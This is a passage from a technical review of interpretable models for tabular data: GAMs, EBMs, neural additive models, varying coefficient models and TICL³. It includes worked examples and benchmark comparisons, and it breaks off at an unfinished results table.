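The idea of using small trees comes from Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), who compared ways of fitting GAMs in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*. They set the average error of spline GAMs to 1.00. On that scale, the error was 1.45 for linear and logistic regression, 0.95 for their best tree-based GAM, and 0.84 for random forests. Fitting a curve to each feature, without interactions, thus closed about four fifths of the gap between the linear models and the forests. They attributed the rest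 to interactions.

### How the software chooses pairs

A table with 20 features has 190 pairs, and one with 5,000 has about 12.5 million. Fitting a full surface to every pair would take too long, so the 2013 paper introduced FAST, a quick test for patterns that the curves leave unexplained.

The drug with two thresholds illustrates the test. Suppose the side effect is 4 percentage points more common in patients over 70 who take more than 30 mg than in other patients, and the four groups below are equally large. Even the best sum of an age curve and a dose curve is then off by 1 percentage point in every group.

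| Group | Extra risk | Best sum of two curves | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70, more than 30 mg | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Over 70, up to 30 mg | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Up to 70, more than 30 mg | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Up to 70, up to 30 mg | 0 | −1 | +1 |

FAST places one threshold on each feature in a pair, which divides the patients into four quadrants, and predicts the average remainder in each quadrant. It tries every combination of thresholds and scores the pair of features by the largest drop in squared error. With thresholds at 70 years and 30 mg, the quadrant averages match the remainder exactly, so this pair gets a high score.

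A threshold on age alone would not reduce the remainders, because they average zero both above and below 70. An ordinary tree chooses one threshold at a time, so its first choice here would be arbitrary. Lou and colleagues therefore fit the surfaces with a tree that tries every threshold on one feature and, for each, finds the best threshold on the other feature separately on each side of the first.

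The surfaces are fitted in a second stage, after the curves are fixed. In the example, the surface would contain the four remainders. A reader has to add the surface to both curves to see that the extra risk is 4 points in one group and zero in the others, because the model spreads this one-sentence rule over three plots.

In a test with ten features, 10,000 rows and 11 true interactions, FAST ranked ten of the true pairs at the top. It took about ten seconds, including the time to fit the curves, while the most accurate existing method took almost a week. But with 100 features, which form 4,950 pairs, FAST needed a million rows or more to rank the pairs reasonably well. In a table with many features and few rows, some of the pairs will probably be chosen by chance, and correlated features can also produce false pairs.

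On ten real datasets, adding pairwise interactions reduced the GAM's error by an average of 16% for regression and 19% for classification. Random forests reduced it by 17% and 21%, so the GA2M was nearly as accurate. On a letter-recognition task, the error rate fell from 17.8% to 8.6%, compared with 6.2% for the random forest. But these models contained up to 1,000 pairwise terms each, with every term shown as a heatmap. Lou and colleagues suggest ranking the terms by how much their contributions vary across the data and reading the largest first. This helps, but 1,000 heatmaps are still too many for a person to check.

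The current software uses fewer surfaces by default, three per feature for classification and five for regression. A table with 100 features would still get 300 or 500. According to InterpretML, 25 to 50 surfaces per feature seems to give the best accuracy in regression but is usually too many to interpret, so there is a tradeoff between accuracy and readability even among glass-box models.

Analysts can also add terms with three or more features to an EBM. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that such terms are usually unnecessary and that the software leaves them out of its plots of the whole model. The standard plots therefore don't fully describe a model that includes them.

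### Curves from neural networks

A neural additive model, or NAM, replaces each feature's table with a small neural network that receives only that feature. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) add up the outputs and train all the networks together by gradient descent. Nobody can make sense of the weights inside such a network, but plotting its single output against its single input shows everything it does.

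NAMs are about as accurate as EBMs without pairs. Their main advantage is that they can be part of a larger model trained by gradient descent. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of the risk of death to data on more than 3,000 COVID-19 patients, using a NAM to produce the coefficients of several treatments. This is a varying coefficient model whose coefficients are sums of curves. As a marker of inflammation rose, the estimated benefit of anticoagulants fell and the estimated benefit of glucocorticoids rose slightly. These estimates may not be the drugs' causal effects, because the patients who were given a drug may have differed from those who weren't in ways the data did not record.

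Agarwal and colleagues also argue that accurate additive models need jagged curves, because real data contain sudden jumps. Ordinary networks tend to smooth these out. In one experiment, they gave each of 100 evenly spaced values of a feature its own random probability, and an ordinary network learned a fairly smooth curve instead of the jumps. They therefore designed a hidden unit that multiplies its input by eʷ instead of w, so that a weight of 4 produces a slope of about 55. On records of intensive care patients, the new units learned jumpier curves, but predictions were about as accurate with either kind of unit, so the jumps did not seem to matter there.

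A NAM grows quickly with the number of features, since each one needs its own network. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, build all the curves from the same small set of functions:

fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ₁h₁(xᵢ) + aᵢ₂h₂(xᵢ) + … + aᵢB h_B(xᵢ)

This model resembles a spline, which adds up fixed bump-shaped functions, except that a single network learns the functions h₁ to h_B, which all features share. Only the coefficients aᵢ₁ to aᵢB are specific to feature i. At the usual settings for both models, including B = 100, this model needs about 73,000 weights for a table with 100 features, while a NAM needs 640,000. With ten features, the two are about the same size.

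The neural basis model still gives the reader one curve per feature, but its curves are more stable than those of NAMs. When Radenovic and colleagues retrained the models on the same data from different random starting points, the NAM curves often diverged, especially where there were few rows, while the neural basis model's curves changed much less. This matters when interpreting a curve, because a bend that disappears after retraining is probably weak evidence about the data.

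Sharing also reduces the number of weights needed for surfaces. For a forest cover dataset with 54 features, the version with pairs needs about 0.5 million weights, while a NAM with pairs needs 10 million. But Radenovic and colleagues did not select pairs, so their model has a surface for each of the 1,431 pairs, and having fewer weights does not make it easier for a person to read.

NODE-GAM, which Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg published in 2022, uses trees again but makes them differentiable. Each yes-or-no test becomes gradual, so a small change in a threshold causes a small change in the prediction, and gradient descent can train all the trees at once. Each tree starts with a blend of all the features, and training narrows the blend to one feature, or to two in the version with pairs. Because NODE-GAM selects pairs while it learns the surfaces, it doesn't need a separate ranking step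 such as FAST.

### Readable curves next to an opaque term

The models so far consist entirely of curves and surfaces, apart from the optional larger terms in an EBM. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, instead add a term that nobody can read:

g(μ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + G(x₁, …, xₚ)

Here G is a transformer that takes in all the features, and the curves come from small single-layer networks. The formula alone does not make the curves meaningful, because G could learn the whole effect of age while the age curve stayed flat, or the age curve could take any shape while G cancelled it out.

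To prevent this, Thielmann and colleagues use dropout, which randomly switches off some of the terms during training. When the age curve is the only term left on, its best prediction is the average outcome at each age. They call this average the marginal effect and prove a limit on how far the curve can differ from it.

The simulations by Thielmann and colleagues are better evidence than the proof, which depends on draws that leave only one curve on. These draws are extremely rare. The simulations used a dropout probability of 0.1. If terms drop out independently at that rate, a given curve in a table with eight features is left on alone about once in 110 million draws. The proof gives a useful bound only by assuming that the error is spread evenly over the combinations of terms.

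In these simulations, the outcome was a sum of known curves plus the product of all the features. With nine features, the curves matched the true ones with an average R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on how the features were encoded, compared with 0.33 for the EBM's curves. The test was hard for the EBM because it could not represent a product of nine features. Results for individual curves varied widely.

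Even a perfectly estimated marginal effect does not show how the prediction changes for a particular patient. The age curve may rise by 5 points between 60 and 80 while G falls by 8 for a patient with a certain combination of other features, so that patient's total falls by 3. A reader can compare the curves with what is known about averages, but can't use them to rule out a strange prediction.

The opaque term probably also accounts for much of the model's accuracy. Across 15 datasets, the model had the best average rank among the seven that Thielmann and colleagues count as interpretable. On the four classification datasets, its AUCs were within 0.003 of those of the EBM with pairs. Its clearest advantages were in regression, including one dataset where its squared error was 0.108, against 0.409 for the EBM. The EBM already had curves and pairwise surfaces, so a gap this large suggests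 interactions among three or more features, which only G could represent.

### Surfaces simple enough to check

A GA2M with no terms of more than two features can be plotted in full, but people may still be unable to make sense of the plots. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the surfaces of EBMs and NODE-GAMs have such irregular contours and sharp local fluctuations that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's example is an EBM that predicts who survived the Titanic. It has far fewer surfaces than the default but still takes many plots to show, and its curves for age and fare are irregular.

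Koike's solution, the bivariate additive model (BAM), restricts each surface to an asymmetric Gaussian hill, which has a single peak and falls away smoothly around it, but can be steeper on one side than on the other. The contribution can also be negative, which turns the hill into a hollow. The model is a constant plus a fixed number of hills, and training selects the pair of features for each. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) restricts the components of an additive model in another way, by first turning each feature into rules and then predicting from those.

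A BAM for the Titanic data needs only three hills. The first peaks at women in first class and raises their predicted chance of survival. The second lowers the chance for older passengers in third class. The third raises it for women travelling without a spouse or siblings, on top of what the first hill adds. Koike compares the first two with historical accounts of the evacuation and finds that they agree. A jagged heatmap makes this kind of check difficult. The check is also easier on the Titanic data, where the answer is well known, than on a new problem.

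Koike then fitted BAMs with 15 hills to six datasets. The first three tasks are to predict California house prices, hourly bicycle rentals and wine quality, and the table gives the typical size of the error for each (root mean squared error, lower is better). The other three are to predict survival on the Titanic, high income and diabetes, and the table gives the AUC for each (higher is better).

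| Model | California Housing | Bikeshare | Wine | Titanic | Adult (income) | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.755 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.825 |
| EBM without pairs | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 | 0.857 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| NODE-GAM without pairs | 0.597 | 100.2 | 0.704 | 0.846 | 0.918 | 0.829 |
| BAM with 15 hills | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
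| EBM with pairs | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.831 |
| NODE-GAM with pairs | 0.538 | 57.6 | 0.685 | 0.844 | 0.919 | 0.832 |

Pairs help much more on some datasets than on others. On Bikeshare, they halve the EBM's error, from 99.8 to 49.4, probably because people cycle at different hours on working days and at weekends. A curve for the hour and a separate adjustment for weekends cannot represent that. Pairs reduce the EBM's error by 16% on California Housing and by 4% on Wine, and they hardly matter on Adult and Diabetes. The differences on Titanic are too small to interpret, because the scores vary by about 0.04 between splits of the data. Pairs do not capture everything even on Bikeshare, where the better of Koike's two opaque models has an error of 40.6.

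Koike describes BAM as comparable in accuracy to standard GAMs, which is roughly right but slightly overstated. On Bikeshare, where interactions are strong, BAM is much more accurate than both GAMs tested, but it is less accurate than both on Wine, Adult and Diabetes. On Diabetes it is no better than logistic regression. The comparison may also favor BAM, because Koike restarted its training ten times on each data split and did not tune the other models.

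Fifteen hills may also be no easier to read than a plain GAM. California Housing has eight features, so the EBM without pairs consists of eight curves, and it predicts better than the 15 hills. The EBM with pairs is much more accurate than either, but Koike used a setting of five surfaces per feature, which is enough to include all 28 possible pairs, and a reader would have 36 plots to check. Each hill is simpler than a free-form surface, but the effect of income on the predicted house price, for example, is spread over every hill that involves income, and the reader has to add these up. Adding hills generally makes the model more accurate but gives the reader more to add up.

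## Coefficient functions learned by boosted trees and neural networks

Kernels and splines rarely work well with more than one or two effect modifiers. Boosted trees and neural networks can handle dozens, so a VCM that uses them to produce its coefficients can capture interactions that a GA2M cannot.

### Boosting the coefficients

Ordinary boosting fits each new tree to the errors that remain. To boost a VCM, Zhou and Hooker work out how each row's error would respond to a small change in each coefficient. With squared error, this gradient for row i and coefficient j is, up to its sign,

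(yᵢ − current prediction for row i) × xᵢⱼ

The product is positive if raising the coefficient would bring the prediction closer to the outcome. It tends to be large where the feature is large, because a change in the coefficient then moves the prediction further. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with a guess for every coefficient function, such as a constant.
2. Compute the product for every row and every coefficient.
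3. For each coefficient, fit a tree that predicts the products from the effect modifiers.
4. Add a small fraction of each tree's output to its coefficient function, then go back to step 2.

In the blood pressure trial with nine combinations of age and dose, for example, the GLM predicts a fall of 3 + 0.433 × dose at every age. If boosting starts from this GLM, the first tree for the dose coefficient is trained on the following numbers.

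| Age | Error at 10, 20 and 40 mg | Error × dose | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −1.3, −3.7, −8.3 | −13, −73, −333 | −140 |
| 60 | 0.7, 1.3, 2.7 | 7, 27, 107 | 47 |
| 80 | 0.7, 2.3, 5.7 | 7, 47, 227 | 93 |

A tree with one split separates the 40-year-olds from everyone else, because this leaves the least variation within the two groups. Zhou and Hooker then use the average product in each group as the tree's output, which requires features on comparable scales. Zakrisson and Lindholm instead use the change in the coefficient that most reduces the group's error, which here is −0.2 mmHg per mg for the 40-year-olds and +0.1 for the others. With their learning rate of 0.01, the coefficient moves from 0.433 to 0.431 at age 40 and to 0.434 at ages 60 and 80. Hundreds of later trees continue the correction and separate the 60-year-olds from the 80-year-olds.

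Zhou and Hooker point out that single trees, like that of Berger and colleagues, are unstable. Sums of trees can also fit borders that a small tree can't. In one simulation with 1,000 rows, three coefficients jumped from 1, 3 and −5 to 0, 10 and 0 across a diagonal line in the space of two modifiers. Each split uses one modifier, so its border must be horizontal or vertical, but 400 boosting rounds reproduced the diagonal well. The result was blurrier in a version with a yes-or-no outcome.

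Zhou and Hooker also prove that, for squared error, the predictions approach the true function as the data grow, and that the coefficients do too if the features vary enough among rows with similar modifiers. The proof requires trees with large leaves, on the order of 1,000 rows in a table of 10,000. Such trees could miss a small group of patients who respond unusually to a drug. Zhou and Hooker expect their method to work best when the modifiers divide the cases into a few large groups, with constant coefficients within each group.

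When there are only two modifiers, people can read the whole model. Zhou and Hooker predicted house prices in Beijing from the floor, the numbers of living rooms and bathrooms, whether the building had an elevator and whether the home had been refurbished. Only longitude and latitude modified the coefficients, so each coefficient can be drawn as a map of the city. In the old centre, the baseline price is high, refurbishment matters more, and elevators and extra bathrooms add little. On the outskirts, where there are more high-rises, elevators and higher floors add more. Someone who knows Beijing could check these maps without looking at any predictions.

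The method's accuracy varied more than Zhou and Hooker's summary suggests. They describe it as nearly on a par with ordinary boosting across 12 tests. The table shows mean squared errors for the six regression tasks (lower is better).

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary boosting | Boosted VCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air pollution | 6,478 | 3,465 | 3,942 |
| Hourly bicycle rentals | 24,590 | 5,791 | 6,596 |
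| StarCraft players | 1.135 | 1.045 | 1.161 |
| Online news | 0.854 | 0.783 | 0.818 |
| Energy use of buildings | 18.01 | 0.56 | 9.86 |
| Power grid stability (× 10⁻⁴) | 10.1 | 4.31 | 4.27 |

The boosted VCM matched ordinary boosting on grid stability and came fairly close on four other datasets, though on the StarCraft data it was no better than the linear model. On building energy, its error was 17 times that of ordinary boosting. It misclassified 20.9% of the MAGIC telescope data, about the same as logistic regression, while boosted trees misclassified 13.0%. The VCM probably did worse because Zhou and Hooker divided the columns into features and effect modifiers. A column that serves only as a feature can't have a curved effect, and two such columns can't interact.

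### Corrections to a GLM

Zakrisson and Lindholm allow every column to be both a feature and a modifier. Their version of boosting starts from a fitted GLM, so each coefficient function is the GLM's weight plus a correction:

βⱼ(z) = βⱼ(GLM) + Δⱼ(z)

If the model uses a log link, the corrections multiply the GLM's prediction. For example, if the GLM predicts 0.10 insurance claims a year for a driver and the correction terms add up to 0.2, the new prediction is 0.10 × e^0.2, or about 0.12. An insurer that already uses a GLM could look up exactly where the new model differs from it.

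The method cycles through the coefficients, updating one at a time and recalculating the errors after every tree. Zhou and Hooker instead build all the trees in a round from the same errors. They considered updating the coefficients in turn, which allows larger steps, but their proof does not cover a fixed order.

Updating the coefficients in turn lets Zakrisson and Lindholm choose a different number of trees for each one. They set aside half of the training data and stop adding trees to a coefficient when further trees no longer reduce the error on that half. A coefficient that does not vary should get no trees and keep its GLM value, so the number of trees roughly indicates how complicated each coefficient is. The total error reduction from each modifier's splits shows which modifiers a coefficient depends on, and the analyst can remove the others. Yao and colleagues note that kernel methods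 offer no comparable way to see which modifiers matter.

The intercept stays constant during boosting, so the coefficients must account for all the structure in the data. This can distort them if the model lacks a feature it needs. In the blood pressure example, the true intercept falls from 4 at age 40 to 2 at age 80. If dose is the only feature and the intercept stays at 3, the fitted slopes are 0.23, 0.50 and 0.57 mmHg per mg, instead of the true 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Adding age as a feature corrects the distortion, because a term of the form β₂(age) × age can make up the difference between the true intercept and 3.

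Zakrisson and Lindholm's trees have a depth of 2, so each tree output depends on at most two modifiers. Every coefficient function is therefore a sum of curves and surfaces, as in a GA2M, and multiplying it by its feature gives interactions among up to three features. In principle, a person could plot the entire model, but with nine modifiers, a single coefficient can have 36 surfaces.

### A network with one output per feature

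*LocalGLMnet* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2021) replaces the trees with a neural network. It feeds all the features into an ordinary network with one output per input. The outputs are the coefficients of a VCM in which every feature modifies every coefficient and the intercept is constant.

Gradient descent trains all the coefficient functions together. For a table with eight features, Richman and Wüthrich used hidden layers of 20, 15 and 10 units, or about 740 weights. Like any VCM without limits on its coefficients, the model can approximate almost any function.

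A feature with a value of zero contributes nothing, whatever its coefficient, which affects how analysts should prepare the data. GLM users often encode a category such as region with one column for each region except a reference region, which has zeros in all of these columns. In LocalGLMnet, the reference region's contribution could then never vary with the driver's age, so Richman and Wüthrich give every region its own column.

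A network almost never outputs exactly zero, so a useless feature still gets small coefficients that fluctuate from row to row. To measure this noise, Richman and Wüthrich add a column of random numbers to the training data and calculate the standard deviation of its coefficient across rows. If a real feature's coefficient is within 3.29 standard deviations of zero in at least 99.9% of rows, its term is a candidate for removal. All features must first be on the same scale.

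This test covers only a feature's own term. A feature with a coefficient of zero can still change other features' coefficients, as sodium would if it changed the weight on bilirubin but added no points itself. Richman and Wüthrich therefore retrain the network without the feature and check that the error on new data does not rise.

### A test with a known answer

Both papers use the same artificial data, so one can compare the two methods with each other and with the truth. The data have eight features, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected outcome is

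x₁/2 − x₂²/4 + |x₃| sin(2x₃)/2 + x₄x₅/2 + x₅²x₆/8

The outcome also includes random noise with a variance of 1, so even the true function has an expected squared error of 1. The true function does not use x₇ or x₈, but x₈ has a correlation of 0.5 with x₂, which could mislead a model. The training and test sets have 100,000 rows each.

| Model | Mean squared error on the test rows |
|---|---|
| Intercept only | 1.792 |
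| GLM | 1.527 |
| Boosted VCM (Zakrisson and Lindholm) | 1.013 |
| LocalGLMnet | 1.005 |
| True function | 0.996 |

The boosted VCM closes 97% of the gap between the GLM and the truth, and LocalGLMnet closes 98%. No purely additive model could get below about 1.28, so both must have found the interactions. But the data suit both models, with many rows, few features and a true function made of simple terms. A GA2M could also represent this function, because no term involves more than two features. Neither paper reports results for an ordinary network or ordinary boosting on these data.

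Zakrisson and Lindholm's separate stopping worked well for x₁, whose true coefficient is always 0.5. This feature got no trees, and the GLM's value of 0.500 was correct. The irrelevant x₇ got 24 trees, a slight overfit, while the features with varying coefficients got between 271 and 563. But x₈ got 220 trees, and its coefficient depended mostly on x₂. The model apparently used x₈ to help represent the effect of x₂.

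Richman and Wüthrich used x₇ as the random column. Its coefficient had a standard deviation of 0.046, so the noise range was about −0.15 to 0.15. Of the other seven coefficients, only that of x₈ stayed within this range, so the test correctly identified the one remaining irrelevant feature. However, Zakrisson and Lindholm found LocalGLMnet's coefficients for x₁ and x₇ noisier than those from their own model. Both teams also warn that different sets of coefficient functions can give the same predictions.

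### Predicting car insurance claims in France

The second shared test uses real data on about 678,000 French motor liability policies. The task is to predict the number of claims on each policy from nine features, including the driver's age, the car's age and power, the region, the local population density and the bonus-malus level, which falls with each accident-free year. Both papers train their models on the same 610,206 policies and test them on the other 67,801. They measure error with the Poisson deviance, which suits count data.

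| Model | Deviance on the test policies (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Intercept only | 25.445 |
| GLM | 24.217 |
| LocalGLMnet | 23.945 |
| LocalGLMnet without two features | 23.912 |
| Ordinary boosting | 23.890 |
| Ordinary neural network | 23.873 |
| Boosted VCM (Zakrisson and Lindholm) | 23.839 |

Even the best model reduces the deviance by only 6%, because claims are rare and largely random. The GLM, which is linear in every feature, achieves 78% of the ordinary network's improvement over the intercept-only model. LocalGLMnet achieves 95%, and the boosted VCM slightly more than 100%. Richman and Wüthrich acknowledge that LocalGLMnet is slightly less accurate than the ordinary network. The flexible models are within 0.11 of one another on a single split of the data, and neither paper gives error bars, so their order could easily change on another split. The GLM is clearly less accurate, but insurers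 often group ages into bands or add interactions by hand, which would probably narrow the gap.

Richman and Wüthrich removed two features, the area code and the car's power. The features' coefficients stayed within the noise range for 97.1% and 98.1% of policies, respectively, short of the required 99.9%, so the test did not strictly justify dropping them. But population density almost determines the area code, and the deviance fell slightly without the two features. In Zakrisson and Lindholm's model, by contrast, the area code had the second-largest average coefficient among the numerical features. The two models probably divided the effect of living in a city differently between area code and population density, which are nearly interchangeable.

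In this test, every feature could modify every coefficient in both models, so an insurer could show each customer a readable sum but not a short rule that covers all customers. Richman and Wüthrich got an overview of LocalGLMnet by plotting the coefficients of 5,000 random policies and fitting curves to the coefficients' derivatives. The curves showed a strong interaction between the driver's age and the bonus-malus level, which makes sense because new drivers start at level 100 and need years without accidents to reach the lowest level. These plots are useful, but they summarise an opaque function after training, much as post hoc explanations do.

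### Networks that produce a linear model for each case

David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola introduced self-explaining networks in 2018. Their basic form is

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

where one network produces the coefficients θ. The hs are concepts, which can be the original features or quantities that a second network learns. For learned concepts, the reader sees a few typical examples of each. On a table that uses the original features, this is almost the same model as LocalGLMnet.

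The main addition is a training penalty that keeps the coefficients close to the prediction's derivatives with respect to the concepts. Without it, a coefficient can be a poor estimate of how much the prediction changes when a feature changes. For instance, a VCM can represent x² as β(x)x with β(x) = x. At x = 3 the coefficient is 3, but the prediction rises by about 6 per unit of x because the coefficient rises too. The penalty discourages this by making the coefficients change slowly between similar cases. A very strong penalty would make the model nearly linear.

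*Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, NeurIPS 2024) cites self-explaining networks as similar earlier work but does not include them in its accuracy tests. Its own model applies the idea directly to the original features. The model is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another model. For each row, it produces a linear model with its own intercept, or one linear model per class if there are several classes. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes the unimportant ones towards zero. "Mesomorphic" here means both deep and linear. TICL³ also gives each case its own linear rule, but does so with the help of a tabular foundation model.

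Kadra and colleagues tested the mesomorphic network on 35 classification datasets, with 690 to 539,383 rows and 5 to 7,201 features. The most informative comparison is with TabResNet, an ordinary network with the same architecture except for its output layer. They found no statistically significant difference between the mesomorphic network, TabResNet and CatBoost. Such a test can miss small differences, but the average loss in AUC was small. On the 33 datasets with tuned scores for all three models, the mesomorphic network averaged 0.001 below TabResNet and 0.007 below CatBoost.

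The mesomorphic network's performance relative to TabResNet may depend on table size. It trailed by the most, 0.010 to 0.013, on four tables with more than 65,000 rows, and led by the most, 0.010 to 0.019, on three tables with at most about 2,100 rows, where scores are noisier. The linear form may act as a mild constraint that improves scores when data are scarce and lowers them slightly when data are plentiful, but seven datasets are too few to be sure.

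Kadra and colleagues also report that their model significantly outperforms neural additive models (NAMs). This is weak evidence about additive models in general, because the NAM they tested must have been badly fitted. A NAM can represent a logistic regression almost exactly, yet this one scored below logistic regression on 18 of the 21 datasets where it has a score. On one of them, its AUC was 0.558, against 0.986 for logistic regression. Its scores are identical in the results for default and tuned settings, which suggests that nobody tuned it.

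The linear model for one row is only a rough guide to similar rows. Kadra and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. They used each point's linear model to classify that point's nearest neighbours from both classes. The linear models were right 84% of the time with ten neighbours and 77% with 200, while guessing would give 50%. The full network classified every point correctly. A loan officer who applied one applicant's equation to the next applicant could therefore reach a different decision from the full model's.

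The linear models explain single predictions quickly, but other methods sometimes explain them better. For the roughly 49,000 rows of a census dataset, the network produced its predictions and explanations in 0.02 seconds, while computing SHAP values for TabResNet took 565 seconds. On artificial data, Kadra and colleagues measured faithfulness, which is high if the features with the largest contributions are also those that affect the prediction most. Their model scored 0.99 when the true function was linear, about the same as a version of SHAP at 0.98. When the function was nonlinear, their model scored only 0.62, while the same version of SHAP scored 0.97. The network computes its prediction exactly as the weighted sum, but the sum doesn't always show which features the prediction depends on, because the features also change the weights.

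### Limiting how much a contribution can vary

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) describes a model that falls between one with a fixed curve for each feature and one whose coefficients are set freely by a network. Each feature has several curves, called experts. A gate takes all the features as input and gives each feature's curves weights that add up to 1. Each feature's contribution is the weighted average of its curves, and the prediction is the sum of the contributions.

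Suppose a feature x has two experts, 2x and −2x. If the gate gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the contribution is 0.75 × 2x − 0.25 × 2x, or x. As the weights change, the contribution can be anything from −2x to 2x, so this is a VCM whose coefficient always lies between −2 and 2. In general, a feature's contribution always lies between its lowest and highest expert curves. A reader can plot these limits as a band for each feature, and they hold for every case, including ones unlike any in the data. LocalGLMnet and mesomorphic networks have no such visible limits.

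During training, a penalty with strength λ pulls each feature's curves together. When λ is very large, the curves coincide, the gate no longer matters, and the model is a GAM. Xiong and colleagues prove that with enough experts the model can approximate any GA2M. In their example, the outcome follows a wave in one feature, and a second, two-valued feature flips the wave upside down. A NAM learns nearly a straight line because the two waves cancel out on average, while the model with experts recovers both waves.

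Xiong and colleagues compared the models on six datasets. Housing contains the California house prices used in Koike's tests, the two MIMIC datasets contain hospital records, and the task for Year is to predict a song's release year. The table gives root mean squared error for Housing, mean squared error for Year (lower is better for both), and AUC for the others (higher is better).

| Model | Housing | MIMIC-II | MIMIC-III | Income | Credit | Year |
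|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.735 | 0.796 | 0.772 | 0.900 | 0.976 | 88.89 |
| EBM without pairs | 0.559 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.927 | 0.974 | 85.81 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.492 | 0.848 | 0.821 | 0.928 | 0.982 | 83.16 |
| Neural Additive Experts | 0.451 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.927 | 0.982 | 78.66 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.501 | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.914 | 0.981 | 78.48 |
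| XGBoost | 0.443 | 0.844 | 0.819 | 0.928 | 0.978 | 78.53 |

Neural Additive Experts roughly matched or beat the ordinary network on all six datasets. Its gains over the EBM with pairs were large on Housing and Year and negligible elsewhere. Part of the gain on Housing may come from the EBM's settings, because Koike's EBM with pairs had an error of only 0.462, though on different data splits.

Xiong and colleagues varied λ on Housing to see how much of this accuracy depends on context. They measured additivity, the average share of the variation in a feature's contribution that the feature's own value explains. It equals 1 for a GAM.

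| Penalty λ | Additivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

The first increases in λ raise the error very little, so some of the variation with context was unnecessary. But raising additivity from 0.64 to 0.90 increases the error by 12%, and a fully additive version is slightly worse than the EBM without pairs. The scores in the comparison come from λ = 0.1, where about 44% of the variation in a typical contribution still depends on the other features.

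Xiong and colleagues argue that their model takes only one plot per feature to explain, while a GA2M may need one for every pair. But each plot shows only the band of contributions a feature can make, not its contribution to a particular prediction. Between longitudes −120 and −119, the band for a house's longitude is wide, and most houses are near the bottom of it. Houses near the coast can be much higher, which a reader can see only by plotting longitude and latitude together. At λ = 0.1, the actual contributions span about 95% of the width of the bands. To find where a particular house falls in the band, the reader has to run the gate, which uses all the features.

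## Linear rules fitted with the help of a tabular foundation model

A network such as LocalGLMnet has to learn its coefficient functions from a single table, which is hard when the table has few rows. Tabular foundation models do well on such tables, so several groups have tried to derive readable rules from them. Eisenberg and colleagues propose TICL³ (Tabular In-Context Local Linear Learning), which uses the foundation model TabICLv2 to find past cases similar to a new one, then fits a linear rule to those cases.

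### How TICL³ builds a rule for one case

The method has five steps, none of which changes TabICLv2's weights:

1. Divide the training rows into five parts. Give TabICLv2 four parts as context and have it predict the fifth, then repeat for each of the other parts. For every row, store the predicted class probabilities and the row's representation, a list of numbers that the network computes internally.
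2. Fit one linear model to the stored probabilities of all the rows. This is the shared model.
3. For a new case, compute its representation and find the 400 training rows with the most similar ones.
4. Fit a second linear model, on those 400 rows only, to the errors of the shared model.
5. Add the coefficients of the two models and use the resulting weighted sum to predict the new case.

Splitting the rows into five parts keeps each row's label out of the data TabICLv2 uses to predict that row. In step 4, a row's weight is proportional to e^(s/0.1), where s is its similarity to the new case, so a row with a similarity of 0.9 counts 2.7 times as much as one with 0.8. Both linear models are elastic nets, which penalise large coefficients and set many coefficients to zero.

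Suppose a lender uses TICL³ to predict defaults, with every feature scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For one applicant, the two models might be as follows.

| | Constant | Debt | Missed payments | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Local correction | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0 |

If the applicant's debt is 1.5 standard deviations above average and their missed payments are 1 above, the predicted probability of default is 0.24 + 0.16 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.53. The shared model alone would give 0.34. TICL³ raises any score below 0 to 0 and lowers any score above 1 to 1, then rescales the classes' scores to add up to 1.

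TICL³ is in effect a varying coefficient model. Each coefficient is a constant plus a correction that depends on the new case, as in Zakrisson and Lindholm's boosted VCM. Step 4 is a kernel-weighted local regression like the classical ones, except that it measures distance between representations rather than between values of an effect modifier such as age, so it doesn't need a bandwidth for each modifier. But a representation depends on all the features through a large network, so nobody can plot the coefficient functions or write them down. A reader can check the shared model as a whole and the summed rule one case at a time.

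Eisenberg and colleagues prove a limit on how far the weighted sum can be from TabICLv2's own prediction:

error ≤ (Lr + ε)(1 + d/√(α(1 − ρ)))

r is the distance from the new case to the farthest of the 400 rows, measured between representations, and L is how quickly the shared model's errors change with that distance. The term ε accounts for the stored predictions having been made with different context rows, and d is the distance between the new case's features and the average features of the 400 rows. The constants α and ρ set the penalty, and at the chosen settings α(1 − ρ) is 0.0075. If a case differs from its neighbours' average by one standard deviation in a single feature, the second factor is already 12.5. The bound is therefore loose for any case that is unusual among its neighbours. It also doesn't show that a local linear model improves on averaging the neighbours' errors, for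 which the second factor would be 1.

### Accuracy on small tables

Eisenberg and colleagues tested TICL³ on four collections of classification datasets, for a total of 386 evaluations. The table gives the average percentage of cases each model classified correctly.

| Collection (datasets) | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TICL³ | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
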